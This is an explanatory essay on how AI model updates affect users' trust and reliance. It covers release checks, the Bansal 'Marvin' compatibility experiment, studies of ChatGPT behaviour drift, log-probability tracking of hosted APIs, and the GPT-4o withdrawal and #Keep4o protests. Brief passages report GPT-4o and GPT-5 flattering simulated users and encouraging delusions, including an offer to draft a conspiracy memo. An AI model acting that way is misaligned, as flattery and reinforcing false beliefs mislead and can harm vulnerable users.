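The companies reversed updates fastest when they were already looking for problems. OpenAI was watching the GPT-4o rollout closely, and Anthropic was conducting an investigation when it released the length rule. The lower effort setting lasted longest, partly because Anthropic had chosen it deliberately and spent weeks making the effort setting easier to see before reversing the change.

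We can't tell from this evidence what share of harmful updates release checks catch. Suppose a company has released five bad updates that people know about. Its checks caught half of the bad updates if it quietly blocked five others, but 95% if it blocked 95. Companies rarely announce that an update failed an internal test and went back for repair, and GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because OpenAI had been planning to launch it within weeks.

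The true share of harmful updates that release checks catch would be lower if some harmful updates have gone unnoticed. People quickly notice when an assistant praises everything or forgets what it was doing, but they are much less likely to notice when it gets slightly worse at spotting security holes. The detailed accounts also come mostly from the companies responsible, which decide what to investigate and how much to publish.

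The FDA expects device makers to record planned changes that fail their tests. If AI companies published similar records, including how many updates they tested, how many they blocked and how many they later reversed, outsiders could begin to estimate how well the checks work.

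## How do updates affect users' trust and reliance?

An update can pass every release check and still leave some users worse off. Suppose a programmer checks an AI assistant's date code because it often gets time zones wrong, but accepts most of its other code unchecked. A new version handles time zones correctly and makes fewer mistakes overall, but it sometimes rounds currency wrongly. The programmer keeps checking the date code, which no longer needs it, and misses the rounding errors, so customers pay the wrong prices.

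### Trust and well-founded reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something without being sure of it, while reliance is behaviour, such as using code without reading it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from research on how people use machines, and adds that appropriate reliance depends on the task and the accuracy of the advice. Reliance is well founded if people depend on the system where it is right and check it where it tends to be wrong.

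Trust can fall while reliance stays much the same. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches a language model's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on the model did not clearly change. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

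People can also rely more on a model without getting better at judging when to rely on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers. A company that only asks users how much they trust a new version won't learn whether they rely on it appropriately.

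### A better teammate and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed experimentally that a more accurate system can make its users do worse. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labeled objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's label or compute the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. The correct labels were random, so workers could learn Marvin's habits but not the task.

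Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted all its recommendations would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the errors followed the same pattern as before. For others, the new version failed only on some of the cases the old one got wrong, such as small blue squares, and these teams did better after the update. For a third group, the new version failed on objects the old one had labelled correctly. These teams did worse than teams that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because the workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

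The pay rates show how this can happen. Suppose a fifth of the objects are blue squares and the old Marvin gets all of them wrong. A worker who computes those and accepts the rest earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Now suppose the new Marvin gets every blue square right but fails on 15% of the objects, all of other kinds. A worker with the old habits earns

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents,

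while someone who accepted everything without thinking would earn 1 cent. What the worker had learned about Marvin is now worse than knowing nothing. Learning the new faults perfectly would bring in 3.4 cents, so each round played with the old habits takes 15 rounds of better earnings to recover.

The game penalized mistakes heavily, but workers saw the result of every decision. A programmer may not discover a rounding error for months, so they could take much longer to relearn where CodeBot fails.

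Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the earlier bank example, the score was 93.3%. They also define an update as compatible for a particular user if the new version is right wherever that user trusted the old one and it was right. By that definition, an error on blue squares doesn't make an update incompatible for a worker who always computes blue squares themselves.

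The researchers then retrained ordinary classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new classifiers were better overall, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' correct answers. Penalising new errors during training preserved more of those answers, with little loss of accuracy until the penalty became large. Where compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* recommends explaining to users how the model has changed.

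Updates to language models also break things that used to work. *MUSCLE* found more newly wrong answers when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates to open models and found no single measure that reliably predicts which answers will go wrong, so a developer would struggle to list them for users. In a small manual test of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found changes in behavior as well as errors. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript on a task that called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, which could break any program that relies on the old format.

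These studies tested models but did not measure how people responded. They make it plausible that Bansal's result applies to chat assistants, but they did not repeat the experiment with them.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes in a chat assistant. It appeared when some users were already complaining that GPT-4 had become less useful, and it compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about chance level, partly because it had become less likely to follow prompts to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

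Chance can't explain changes that large. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Their coding result is harder to interpret. Code from both models was less likely to run in June, but *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* points out that the researchers did not check whether the code did what the prompt asked.

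Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the many readers who concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they explained that a model gets its capabilities from long and expensive initial training, while later fine-tuning strongly affects how it responds to a particular prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that they saw no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the model's capabilities. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

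This reply is convincing about the model but less reassuring to users. Someone whose old prompt has stopped working can't use the ability until they find a new prompt, and they may reasonably conclude that the model has lost it.

An experiment with image generators suggests how much prompts can matter. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing at least ten prompts. Some got DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, and the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through it to find out why. If *Q*(model, prompts) is the average similarity to the target, the total gain splits into two parts:

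gain = [*Q*(new, old prompts) − *Q*(old, old prompts)] + [*Q*(new, new prompts) − *Q*(new, old prompts)].

The better model accounted for 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to it, mostly by trial and error. For another group, software silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which erased 58% of the improvement. An automatic aid can therefore hinder people who are learning how a new model works.

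Nobody in this experiment switched models partway through, so nobody had old habits to unlearn. Even old prompts produced better pictures on the new model than on the old one, so users who kept their old habits would only have missed part of the benefit, whereas users in Bansal's game lost money by keeping theirs.

### Changes in hosted models since then

Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. To find changes that providers had not disclosed, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which software can call a model) every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the likeliest first tokens of its reply. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the average logarithm of the probability of token *i* over 24 hourly samples,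 and there are *k* tokens, the change from one set of samples to the next is

*S* = (1/*k*) Σ |*a*<sub>i</sub>(before) − *a*<sub>i</sub>(after)|.

These averages vary a little even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers reported a change only when *S* was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, whose users might expect more stability than usual. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

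At GPT-4.1's price, monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year. The method can't show whether a change came from the weights, the standing instructions or the hardware, or whether it made the answers worse. Detecting a change could prompt a customer to rerun more expensive tests.

Other measurements show larger changes in behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a pinned model at a low reasoning setting initially reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, and later in none. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) reported the reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour mentioned earlier, comparing their own October 2025 results with another project's from August. In conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August,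 and by October the proportions had roughly reversed.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had said they needed more time to move important uses, such as developing creative ideas, off GPT-4o, and that they preferred its style.

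The second withdrawal was more orderly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but stay available to software developers for the time being. According to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure is also a poor guide to how many users would have preferred GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers and had made a newer model the default.

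*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. About 27% expressed attachment. One user, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 6% expressed both dependence and attachment.

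The two losses need different remedies. A better model or prompt may restore the creative professional's work, but neither would bring back Rui, because Rui's user believed the companion existed only in GPT-4o.

These percentages describe protesters, not ChatGPT users as a whole. The posts came from only 381 accounts, some possibly automated, and all were in English on one platform. People who liked GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had little reason to use the hashtag. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers far more posts, about 57,000, but they also come from the movement. Slightly more of them discussed OpenAI's response and users' trust in the company than discussed experiences of the model itself, which suggests that OpenAI's handling of the change became a separate grievance.

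Complaints also can't establish how the model changed. Many users called GPT-4o's successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no earlier published study that had measured this, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found that in ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, including flattery and encouragement of delusions. In one conversation about a vaccine conspiracy, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo. GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn.

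That comparison used 14 conversations with each model in the chat interface, all with a simulated user and about difficult subjects, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o was bad for most people who liked it. But it does show why a loss of trust is weak evidence that an update made a system worse. Some people may have trusted GPT-4o partly because it agreed with them when it shouldn't have, and a less agreeable model could be safer for them to rely on even if they liked it less.

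### Trust in a system that never improves

Leaving a model unchanged can also reduce users' trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people trusted an AI system more as they saw it perform accurately. When they had relied on it and it turned out to be less accurate than they were themselves, both their trust and their own performance dropped on the next task. A fixed assistant will disappoint its users in this way more often as it falls behind new software libraries.

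The evidence for this is indirect, because the study examined reactions to individual errors, not to a system's failure to improve. Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that his models never got better with use is more direct, but it comes from one user. The #Keep4o posts are evidence to the contrary, since some people valued GPT-4o for staying the same.

### Notice, explanation, choice and time

The simplest way to help users is to tell them when a model has changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 10 February 2026, for example, announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that improved the style and quality of its responses. Users who read this know when the model changed, which helps if something breaks, but they don't know which tasks to check.

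Examples may be more useful. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and received an updated version. Most then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just made corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

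When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected. The second group did worse than chance, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which demonstration worked better.

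Another group received only a notice and had to accept every update. Their agents ended up the worst, averaging 8.11 points, compared with 9.77 for the group that saw the biggest differences. Since they had neither a demonstration nor a choice, the result doesn't show how much either would have helped alone.

CodeBot's developer could similarly show programmers a few tasks from their own projects on which the old and new versions wrote very different code. This would be harder than in the grid game, where every move had a known score. Still, it seems more promising than a reassuring explanation, which could increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, as it did in Kim's experiment.

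Being able to choose a version mattered a great deal to the people who protested about GPT-4o. Lai found demands about rights or fair treatment in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% made such demands. Language about grief and attachment showed no clear difference between posts that mentioned a loss of choice and those that didn't. This is a correlation in what people wrote, and someone already angry about their rights is more likely to mention choice, so it doesn't prove that keeping the old model available would have prevented the protest. In comments collected by *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), though, people with different complaints wished they could choose the old model. One had cried all morning over a lost bond, and another found the new model's reasoning poor.

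Being able to choose a version protects people's work only if they can tell which version is better for it. In Solomon's experiment, people who had a choice but little useful evidence made most of the wrong decisions. Companies also rarely offer the choice for long. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which customers can finish projects and adapt their tools to the new model.

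Individual subscribers had 15 days between the final announcement and GPT-4o's retirement, while business customers had 64 days for their customised versions. Subscribers who took the first withdrawal as a warning had about six months to prepare. Time probably helps people relearn a system. Workers' performance in Bansal's game stabilised again after the update, and Jahani's participants improved their prompts by experimenting. But neither experiment compared notice periods, so they don't show whether two weeks is enough.

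Time to adapt may help someone who has lost a companion less, but it would at least allow a farewell, which one #Keep4o poster regretted not having. Lai suggests that companies also offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Lai bases these proposals on complaints, and the last could be hard to reconcile with safety if users most want to keep the old model's readiness to agree with them.
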